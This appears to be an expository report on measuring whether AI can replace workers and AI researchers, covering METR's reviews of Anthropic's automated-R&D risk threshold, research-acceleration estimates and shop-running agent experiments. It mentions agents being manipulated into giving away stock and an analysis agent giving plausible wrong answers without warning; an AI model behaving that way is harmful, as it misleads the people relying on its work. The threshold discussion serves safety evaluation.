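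METR also doubted that employees could judge whether AI could replace AI researchers. Its randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's own estimates. It was especially sceptical when respondents guessed what a model could do with better tools after spending little time with that model.

METR considered the wording a smaller problem. Employees read at the start of the survey that their answers would help rule the threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The sample size was another minor issue, since even with a random sample of 16, a unanimous no could still occur if about one employee in six disagreed.

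Five employees initially gave a different answer from the rest. Anthropic contacted them, and four then put the chance below 50 per cent. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

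METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a scientific field. Anthropic could also have tested replacement directly by giving the model an entry-level researcher's work for a month and counting how often a colleague had to step in.

Another of METR's objections applies even to a perfect survey. Suppose AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people chose only the overall direction. The researchers' jobs would not be fully automated, but AI progress could still become much faster, which is what makes automated research dangerous.

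### A threshold based on pace

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises Anthropic's July 2026 policy for this case. A model meets the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI automating the work rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. The company's later verdicts cover both this doubling and whether a model could substitute for its staff.

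AI's effect on the pace of work can differ from its ability to replace the workers. AI had multiplied the invented software studio's pace by five, yet the studio would lose most of its output if the people left. The bookkeeping office's AI could do nearly all of the bookkeepers' work but had raised output only slightly. The studio would meet a threshold based on pace, but the office would not. Such a threshold is reasonable for a safety policy, which has to account for speed, but it is a poor measure of whether anyone's job is automated.

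The first relevant verdict of 2026 came in June, before the change of policy. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were too easy to show the model's limit.

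In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It had become less confident of this because models were getting top marks on its most concrete tests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

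The September judgments were firmer. A system card is a company's report on its tests of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 places that model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model was far from substituting for its researchers and that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling attributable to AI. METR (2026), which had ten working days to test Opus 5.5, considered whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

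Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards for approved users. METR (2026) found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can check, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic again did not declare the threshold met, although it had just told investors in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) rejects Anthropic's decision because METR had published a much more detailed study only days earlier, with an estimate of nearly two.

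### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out that study. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

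They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

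Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it, but they think causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

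Whether this crosses Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how one reads the policy. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. If the overall pace is 1.9 times its earlier level, AI's share brings it to about 1.7 times. Both figures fall short of the "AI-attributable 2× acceleration" that Anthropic looked for in Opus 5.5. But Cotra reads the policy as requiring only that progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause, and on that reading she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

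Whether progress counts as a doubling also depends on the comparison period. METR compared the past year with an average over the previous nineteen months, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If those two rates differ, the same progress could be a doubling of one but not the other. The policy also concerns capabilities overall, while the index is less informative about work without clear answers.

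Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted it to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that there were redactions. The public therefore has good reason to believe that the evidence persuaded METR's researchers, but can't judge whether it justified their conclusions.

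### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra, who didn't work on the study, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Researchers improve only the methods. If better methods normally supply half of all progress, and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they normally supply two-thirds, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

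Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that

pace of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power is fixed, doubling the rate at which methods improve takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

Finally, good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Keeping up the new pace for several months therefore takes more labour than reaching it did. Cotra roughly estimates that today it would take ten times the labour, as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day in the outside world. She stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

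Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to confirm the estimate, but METR had criticised this kind of self-report in May. In a March survey of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that such a survey mostly captures "vibes" and doesn't correspond to any particular notion of a speed-up. METR doubts even the lower figures from its own survey of 349 technical workers, in which the median worker reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

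Even a reliable measurement of a tenfold speed-up wouldn't show whether the AI had met Cotra's removal thresholds because, as with the automated coder, a speed-up doesn't show how much the AI would produce alone. If the researchers left, every experiment might stop, or the AI might carry on almost as before.

### OpenAI's research intern

In 2025, OpenAI promised an automated research intern by September 2026, and in *Research acceleration* (2026) it announced that it had succeeded. By its definition, the intern does "well-defined research tasks" while people direct it, and some of these tasks would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days.

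OpenAI's definition covers execution and leaves the goal and most of the framing to people. It is easier to meet than Anthropic's original test, because even an entry-level researcher has to notice when an assigned experiment makes no sense. OpenAI announced its intern in the same month that Anthropic found Opus 5.5 far from substituting for researchers, and both could be right because they used different standards. Gear Live (2026) adds that OpenAI chose the target and the definition, and also judged whether it had met them.

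The most widely quoted of OpenAI's figures is that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so 3.1 of them come to just under 25 hours, slightly more than one agent running day and night for each researcher at work. The figure also includes all the time agents run, regardless of what they achieve. If a researcher starts three agents on the same bug and keeps the best fix, the running time of all three is added to the total.

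Usage isn't substitution, since a company can use a great deal of something that would be useless without its staff. Farms use tractors all day. The same weakness affects most of the numbers that companies publish about automated research:

| Measure | Figure | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level | Longer programs, or jobs nobody bothered with before |
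| Share of merged code that Claude wrote at Anthropic | Over 80% | Engineers spending more time on instructions and reviews |
| Agent time at OpenAI | 3.1 workdays per human workday | Agents running overnight or repeating one another's work |
| Experiments per researcher at OpenAI | Highest since records began in January 2025 | More computing power |
| Successful tasks of 4–8 hours that needed human intervention at OpenAI | Over half | Researchers choosing easier or harder tasks |
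| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Tuning models to benchmarks |

Of these, the rate of intervention is closest to a removal test, because each intervention is a point where a person supplied something. OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks grew more complex. Some interventions probably kept the work from failing, while others may have saved the agent only a few minutes. OpenAI could better distinguish the two by rerunning a sample of the tasks with nobody allowed to step in.

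In its May review, METR also recommended tracking how efficiently training methods use computing power over time and how much a company spends on each input to its research. If methods improve faster while the number of staff and the computing power for experiments grow as before, something else is contributing, and AI is the obvious candidate. These measures help identify acceleration early, but again don't show which staff could be removed.

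OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a list that Epoch AI developed. The list runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing, to communicating the results. Output of every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote. That small share is only weak evidence that people still do the planning, because planning doesn't take many words. OpenAI provides better evidence when it says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide when to scale up a system.

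### Choosing the next step

Claude is already far better than people at some research work when somebody else sets the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

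Anthropic tested whether Claude could also choose what to try. It looked at real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. It gave various models only the work up to each of those moments and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude model, which had access to how the session ended, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

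The judge preferred the proposal from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 64 per cent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. With 129 cases, chance could easily move either figure by four points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so these percentages don't show that Claude had better judgement than they did. Even someone with worse judgement could often improve on the researchers' mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the cases mainly to compare one model with the next.

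It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20 per cent of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, the judge would prefer its proposals in more than half of all comparisons only if about two-thirds of a researcher's decisions were detours.

The second set of cases also shows that the judge didn't simply favour Claude, but it can't remove the effect of hindsight. The judge knew how each session ended, which counts against the researcher when the researcher's choice had failed and against the model when that choice had worked. Nobody followed the model's suggestions in either set to see where they led. Anthropic could find out by restarting some of the sessions from the point of that choice, once with the researcher's next step and once with the model's.

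In all these sessions, the researcher had already decided that the crash or the poor score was worth investigating, so the test measures judgement within a problem. *TastyBench* calls this tactical taste, which includes designing experiments that separate one hypothesis from another. Finding the failed payments took what the paper calls strategic taste, which covers choosing a good problem and noticing when an anomaly deserves attention.

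### Whether research judgement is another learnable skill

Two other tests support different conclusions. In one, by the company P-Zero Research, a model chooses experiments and a fixed coding agent carries them out, so that coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Matches Best Human Baseline Using About 43% of Resources* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 matched the best human baseline across eight AI research tasks, again chosen by somebody else, with less than half of the experimental resources.

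*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to choosing a problem. Models read pairs of proposals for AI safety research and judged which was better. Experienced researchers had scored the same proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test used only the 92 pairs on which they felt strongly. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. With so few pairs, 60 per cent is only just distinguishable from luck. Because the test measures agreement with experts, a model would also lose marks for spotting a good idea that the experts had underrated.

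Some people expect AI systems to learn judgement, as they have learned other abilities that once seemed out of reach. In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark give the example of explaining why a joke is funny, which AI systems failed at for a time and then learned to do. They treat the rise from 51 to 64 per cent as an early sign of the same pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data. Todd expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and to be plausibly near full automation by the end of that year.

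The opposing view is that more data and computing power may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Favaro and Clark take this possibility seriously, although they think progress is unlikely to stall. They write that it is unclear whether today's training methods could produce the ability to choose problems. If they can't, AI will need a new idea as important as the design behind current language models.

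The strongest reason to doubt that AI can replace AI researchers is that feedback on the choice of research problems is slow and incomplete. Developers can find out within hours that a model picked a bad experiment, and they can generate thousands of examples to train on. A choice of research problem may take years to pay off, and nobody learns what the rejected problems would have led to. Training a model to agree with experts avoids the wait, but it also teaches the model their mistakes. The difference in feedback would explain why Opus 5.5 did so well at choosing experiments while Fable 5 did poorly at ranking proposals, though the two tests differ in too many other ways to be sure.

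But people face the same shortage of feedback, and some still develop good judgement. They learn it partly from smaller decisions and from other people's successes and failures, and a model can learn from far more of those than any person could. So judgement about how to work on a given problem seems learnable, and models are already learning it. The evidence is too thin to say with much confidence whether they can also learn to choose the problem.

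Favaro and Clark add that the dispute may matter less for the pace of progress than it seems. Breakthrough ideas in AI arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. They estimate that setting direction makes up less than 10 per cent of the work. If it took 5 per cent of a researcher's time and AI did everything else instantly, the researcher could do 20 times as much work. The company would still need somebody to set direction, and how many people it needed would depend on how many directions it had the computing power to pursue.

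## What happens in workplaces when AI takes over the work

Many of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census had disappeared by 2010. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) found that only one of them, elevator operator, disappeared mainly because of automation. Others disappeared for different reasons: boarding-house keepers lost their customers, and telegraph operators were no longer needed once the telegraph fell out of use. Fox News reports that falling demand ended 32 of the occupations and obsolete technology ended five.

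### How elevator operators disappeared

According to Fox News, the automatic elevator dates from 1900, but Americans took another fifty years to feel comfortable in one. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex* shows that the number of elevator operators grew from about 41,000 in 1920 to 97,000 in 1950, then fell to 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970.

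The change was faster in New York, where a union president estimated that the number of elevator operators fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, according to Realtime1960s, a site that retells the news of that decade. Some passengers were afraid to get into an empty automatic elevator, and some newer buildings installed television cameras. So operators had been making people feel safe as well as working the controls, though probably nobody had listed reassurance among their tasks.

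Elevator operators were still employed in 1950, half a century after the invention that made them unnecessary, so employment alone doesn't show whether a job can be automated. Bessen describes a more recent forecast that is hard to judge for the same reason. In 2013, a group of researchers decided that existing technology could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants and couriers. Three years later, none of them had been fully automated. Bessen concludes that either the researchers were wrong or there were large economic or technical obstacles. Three years is short compared with the elevator's fifty, but accountants are still working ten years later.

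Elevator operators disappeared because a ride eventually required none of their labour. In the nineteenth century, machines took over 98 per cent of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth, but the number of weavers rose because cloth became cheaper and people bought much more of it. If each weaver worked about the same hours as before, output must have grown more than fiftyfold. If machines had taken over the last 2 per cent as well, no increase in demand would have kept the weavers employed.

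### Counting hours instead of people

The number of employees is therefore a poor measure of how far a company has automated its work. A better one is human hours per unit of accepted output:

hours per unit = (setup + instructions + checking + repair + work people still do themselves) ÷ results accepted

A result is accepted if the customer or employer can use it without further work. The hours counted include time spent on rejected results. They also include time worked by contractors and the supplier's staff, because the work depends on them even though they aren't on the payroll.

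Suppose an office produces 1,000 reports a month, and each takes a person one hour. AI then cuts the time by 80 per cent, to 12 minutes, and the lower price raises demand sixfold.

| | Reports | Human hours per report | Total human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| With AI, demand up sixfold | 6,000 | 0.2 | 1,200 |
| Without AI, demand halves | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| AI does everything | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |

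With AI, total hours rise by 20 per cent, so the office hires people even though AI does most of the work on each report. If demand for reports halves instead, the office may dismiss half its staff without automating anything.

Setup makes early figures for human time per task look worse than later ones. One of Every's automations makes PowerPoint presentations using 24 sets of instructions and 18 small programs, and each presentation costs $62 in computing. If people took 60 hours to build it, that adds three hours to each presentation when spread over 20, but only six minutes when spread over 600. Maintenance time doesn't shrink this way. The company gave each employee a personal agent, but the agents quickly became outdated when employees gave up on them. It went back to agents shared by a team or by everyone, and has engineers maintain them.

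Estimates of the labour saved also depend on whose hours are counted. Bessen's statistics for 1980 to 2013 show that occupations using computers more also grew faster, by about 1.7 per cent a year at the average level of use. But an occupation grew more slowly when other workers in its industry used computers, and with both effects included, the gain was only 0.45 per cent a year. Desktop publishing, for example, let graphic designers lay out pages themselves, which created work for designers and removed it from typesetters. A study of designers alone would have shown only the added work, while the total hours both occupations spent per finished page would have shown how much labour the technology saved.

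If the human hours spent per unit fall to zero and customers keep accepting the results, the company has already carried out a removal test. Hours that are low but above zero don't mean that an AI would pass one.

### Every's support agent

Customer support is a good place to apply the measure, because companies already count conversations. In one week in May 2026, an AI agent called Fin took part in 65 per cent of Every's 202 support conversations. It closed 81 without a human, or 40 per cent of the total. The other 121 needed a person, including about 50 that Fin had joined.

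Closing 40 per cent of the conversations probably saved much less than 40 per cent of the work, because the questions an AI agent can finish alone are the easiest ones. Suppose a person would have needed 4 minutes for each of Fin's 81 conversations and needs 15 minutes for each of the others. Fin then saves 5.4 hours out of 35.7, or 15 per cent. If an engineer spends three hours a week maintaining Fin, the saving drops to 2.4 hours.

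Waqqas Mir, the customer service manager at Every, now spends less time answering basic questions and more time handling difficult cases and building the system that answers the basic ones. Hours worked per conversation should include the time Mir spends building that system, which a count of the questions Mir answers would leave out.

A closed conversation also may not mean the problem was solved, because some customers give up. A company could count a conversation as accepted only if the customer doesn't return with the same problem within two weeks.

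Shipper points out that Every has grown from four people to about 30 since GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, while automating everything it could. He takes this as evidence that automation creates more human work. That may be true, but a company that writes about AI and sells AI products would probably have grown in those years anyway. The company would need to publish its hours per article or per support conversation to separate the two explanations.

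### Klarna's few thousand agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is known for replacing support staff with AI and then hiring people again. Its assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of the company's chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 agents. Finextra reports that the company's workforce fell from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year because Klarna didn't replace people who left, and that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to reduce it to 2,000. Gizmodo describes the fall to 2,000 as if it had already happened.

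In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". But the company changed less than this suggests. Fortune (2025) reports that it was hiring freelance support agents but still not replacing other employees who left. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the freelancers would log in from home when needed, and that Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" whom Klarna was paying through outside companies. The shrinking payroll that commentators were watching therefore left out thousands of people who answered Klarna's customers.

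Judging by Klarna's figures, the assistant also seems to have taken the quickest conversations. If 700 agents had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, each would have handled about 3,300, or roughly 20 an hour. People could do that only if most chats were very short or they handled several at once. If 2,000 outside agents handled the remaining third, about 1.15 million conversations, each had about 575 a month, or one every 17 minutes. On these assumptions, the assistant handled two-thirds of the conversations but did only about a quarter of the work. The estimate is rough because the number of outside agents comes from a year later and some of them may have done other work.

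By early 2026, according to Sacra, Klarna estimated that its AI assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, up from 700, even as the company promised that customers could always reach a person. Klarna also planned to have people serve its most valued customers while AI answered easy questions. The increase could come from a better assistant or from more customers. Klarna could show which by publishing how many human hours, including contractors' hours, it takes to solve a customer's problem.

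### A fridge in an office

Running a shop is closer to a whole job than answering support questions, because somebody has to decide what to sell. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real situations, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. People gave the model, nicknamed Claudius, the goal of running a profitable shop without going bankrupt. Claudius chose the stock and set the prices, while Andon's staff filled the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

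The shop lost money, and Anthropic wrote that it would not have hired Claudius. Some mistakes were poor execution, such as selling metal cubes for less than they cost. Others came from not noticing what mattered. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also announced that it would stop giving discount codes, but resumed within days.

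With newer models and better tools, the shop had mostly stopped having loss-making weeks by December and had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) attributes much of the improvement to a rule that Claudius must research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. People wrote the rule, so some of the improvement came from human framing. The customers had also become easier to deal with, because Anthropic's employees were getting tired of asking for discounts. When Wall Street Journal reporters became the customers of a similar machine, they persuaded it to give away all its stock.

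People still had to approve every purchase, deliver the goods, stack the shelves and step in when the agents made bad decisions. Claudius and a second agent, which acted as its chief executive, were ready to agree to buy onions in January at a fixed price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Anthropic concluded that the agents needed "a great deal of human support". A weekly profit doesn't show how much of that support each sale required.

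By June 2026, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying of the vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Fortune, 2026). Petersson has a commercial interest in saying so, since Andon later began offering its software to other businesses. But the claim is plausible for a vending machine, which has few products and regular customers.

### A shop and a café

Andon's next experiments gave AI more to decide. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It chose to sell books, candles, prints and games. People supplied the goal and the location, but Luna did most of the framing,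 including deciding what kind of shop might make money there.

Luna seems to have decided badly. By September, it had $60,000 left, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI, according to a reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter tried to buy a soda from the clerk, who wasn't allowed to sell it and told the reporter to phone Luna to order it. Luna took the order as a request for a lollipop. The AI added human time to a sale that a clerk could have finished in seconds. "It's almost like I'm running the store", the clerk said in another interview.

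In August the store made the news because Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had forgotten it, and only issued warnings and arranged training. Andon's staff eventually told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and the staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. People had done the most important part of the manager's work by noticing that the problem needed a decision, which someone who read only the headline would not realize.

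Andon also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Andon told Mona to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. Mona arranged the electricity, a permit for outdoor seating and accounts with suppliers. Baristas prepared and served the food. Mona sometimes ordered bread too late for the day's sandwiches, and it bought canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

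The café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. By the time of Landymore's article in May, total sales were only $5,700, and Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Much of the early trade probably came from curious visitors. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that in November the café still wasn't profitable, that it made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in. If just one barista works an eight-hour day, each sale on most days takes more than 48 minutes of human time, not counting work by Andon's staff.

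These losses are weak evidence that AI can't manage a shop. Plenty of people also open cafés that lose money, and Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Andon would learn more by giving a human manager the same budget for a similar shop nearby. The experiments are better evidence of how much the shops depend on people. Fortune describes Andon's businesses as having no human decision-makers, but people at Andon prompted and approved at least one of Luna's most important decisions. If the clerks and baristas left, the café would stop making sales and nobody would put out the shop's stock.

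### Layoffs and hidden workers

A fall in staff numbers doesn't always mean that AI has replaced people. In May 2026 the software company ClickUp dismissed about 22 per cent of its staff. Shipper suspects that the company wasn't doing well, and says that firms often attribute ordinary layoffs or changes of strategy to AI. This is a guess about ClickUp, but it can be tested. If AI took over the work, customers should still be getting the same results from fewer human hours. If the company closed a product or lost customers, its output should have fallen along with its staff.

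A company can also move the work to people whom outsiders don't see. *This cafe is run by robots* (Baker, 2026) describes a Tokyo café where disabled people working from home control the robots. The café is open about this and proud of it, but another business could present the same arrangement as AI. Hours per unit would be no lower, because the hours of the person controlling the robot count as much as a waiter's.

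Sometimes customers do the hidden work. Bessen doesn't count airline check-in kiosks as automation, because they moved work from ticket agents to travellers and may have increased the total. An AI support agent that makes customers explain a problem three times has the same effect. Customers' time is harder to measure than employees' time, but a company that leaves it out could appear to have automated work that it has only shifted to customers.

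### People who stay for other reasons

Staffing can also make AI look less capable than it is, because a business may have to keep a person to hold a licence, sign documents or take the blame even if AI does all the work. Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone who works for Luna, so that nobody's livelihood depends only on an AI's judgement. UNB reports that Emrah Karakaya of Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology asks who would be responsible if the café's food made someone ill.

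When a person must approve an AI's work, the number of corrections they make helps show whether they are still doing part of the job. Suppose an accountant must sign 500 tax returns that an AI has prepared. If the accountant corrects 100 of them, they are still doing some of the work, but if they correct only two, they may be there mainly because the law requires it, unless those two mistakes would have cost more than all the other returns were worth. The company should therefore record how many mistakes the accountant corrects and what each would have cost.

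Some customers want to deal with a person. Shipper says that many people who call support lines try to find out whether they are talking to a machine and how to reach a human. If customers refuse to accept an answer from a machine, the human's hours belong in the total, because the company has no accepted result without them. But this preference can fade, as it did among elevator riders.

It can be hard to tell whether customers want human contact or just better service. Finextra presents Klarna's new hiring as recognition that people often want to talk to a human, while Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that quality had fallen. A support department could test which explanation is right by having people relay the AI's answers word for word to some customers while the AI answers others directly. If customers are much happier with the answers relayed by people, they want human contact.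 If both groups are equally annoyed, the answers need to improve.

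## A worked judgement of one job

Suppose the subscription company wants to know whether an AI system can replace its cancellation analyst. It could find out by running a trial that applies the definitions given earlier. The trial below and its results are invented, but researchers and regulators have used most of its parts in real trials.

One analyst writes only 12 reports a year, which is too few for a useful comparison. So suppose the company sells 30 products, employs several analysts with the same job, and needs a report on every product each month. It divides the products at random into three groups of ten for six months, which gives 60 reports per group. Analysts use the AI as they do now for the first group, the AI works alone on the second, and analysts work without the AI on the third.

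The AI working alone gets what a new analyst would get, including the company's records, past reports and a way to write to colleagues. Its only instruction is the standing goal of reporting each month on why the company is losing customers, so that the company can keep more of them. The company logs anything else that people tell the AI.

Managers accept or reject each report without being told who wrote it. They should also guess whether a person or an AI wrote it, because if they usually guess correctly, their opinion of AI could affect their decisions.

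In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) used random assignment on a much larger scale. About 70,000 job applicants were interviewed by either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, and those interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer. But human recruiters still evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire, so the AI replaced people only in conducting the interview. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that the trial covered one recruitment provider and one family of jobs.

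An experiment at Alibaba removed even less human involvement. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes how the company randomly assigned 647 customer service workers either to supervise an AI agent on suitable chats and handle the rest themselves, or to handle every chat. The experiment can show whether the AI helps, but not what would happen if the workers left. To find that out, the subscription company needs a group in which the AI works alone.

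The company should also choose its limit and calculation method before it sees any results. Jabarian and Henkel did something similar by attaching an analysis plan to their trial's public registration, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025).

### The first verdict

| | Reports accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts with AI | 54 of 60 | 90% |
| AI alone | 42 of 60 | 70% |
| Analysts alone | 48 of 60 | 80% |

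The loss from removing the analysts is

1 − 42/54 ≈ 22%

This is below the 25 per cent limit from Planned Obsolescence, so the AI seems to pass. It doesn't reach parity, because 42 is less than 48. Without the AI, the company would lose only 11 per cent of its accepted reports.

With 60 reports per group, however, chance could have changed these results a lot. The usual way to find the margin of error for a ratio is to work with its natural logarithm. Here the ratio is 42/54, or 0.778, and its logarithm is −0.251. The standard error is

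√(1/42 − 1/60 + 1/54 − 1/60) ≈ 0.095

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −0.437 to −0.065. Converting these back from logarithms gives ratios of 0.65 and 0.94, so the loss could be anywhere from about 6 to 35 per cent, which may put the AI well within the limit or well outside it. The result on parity is just as uncertain, since the AI's acceptance rate could be anywhere from 25 percentage points below the analysts' to 5 points above it.

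Medical researchers have a stricter rule for such cases. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested whether using AI to help read breast scans led to more cancers appearing between screenings. They decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 per cent higher with AI. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18, still within that margin.

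The analyst's replacement fails by that rule because the unfavourable end of its interval is 35 per cent. With 60 reports per group, the AI had 42 accepted and would have needed 48 to pass. If the acceptance rates stayed at 90 and 70 per cent, the company would need almost 1,600 reports per group to show that the loss was below 25 per cent.

The true uncertainty is probably even greater, because the calculation treats the 60 reports as independent. They cover only ten products, and if the AI has trouble with a product in January, it may have trouble with it again in February.

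Managers can also accept a report that is wrong. *Fail Loudly* (2026) tested an AI agent on 1,054 data-analysis tasks, and in 405 of them the agent gave a plausible but incorrect answer without warning. A system with extra checks reduced this to 289. The company should therefore recheck a sample of accepted reports a few months later against what it has since learned about why customers left.

### When the usual question is wrong

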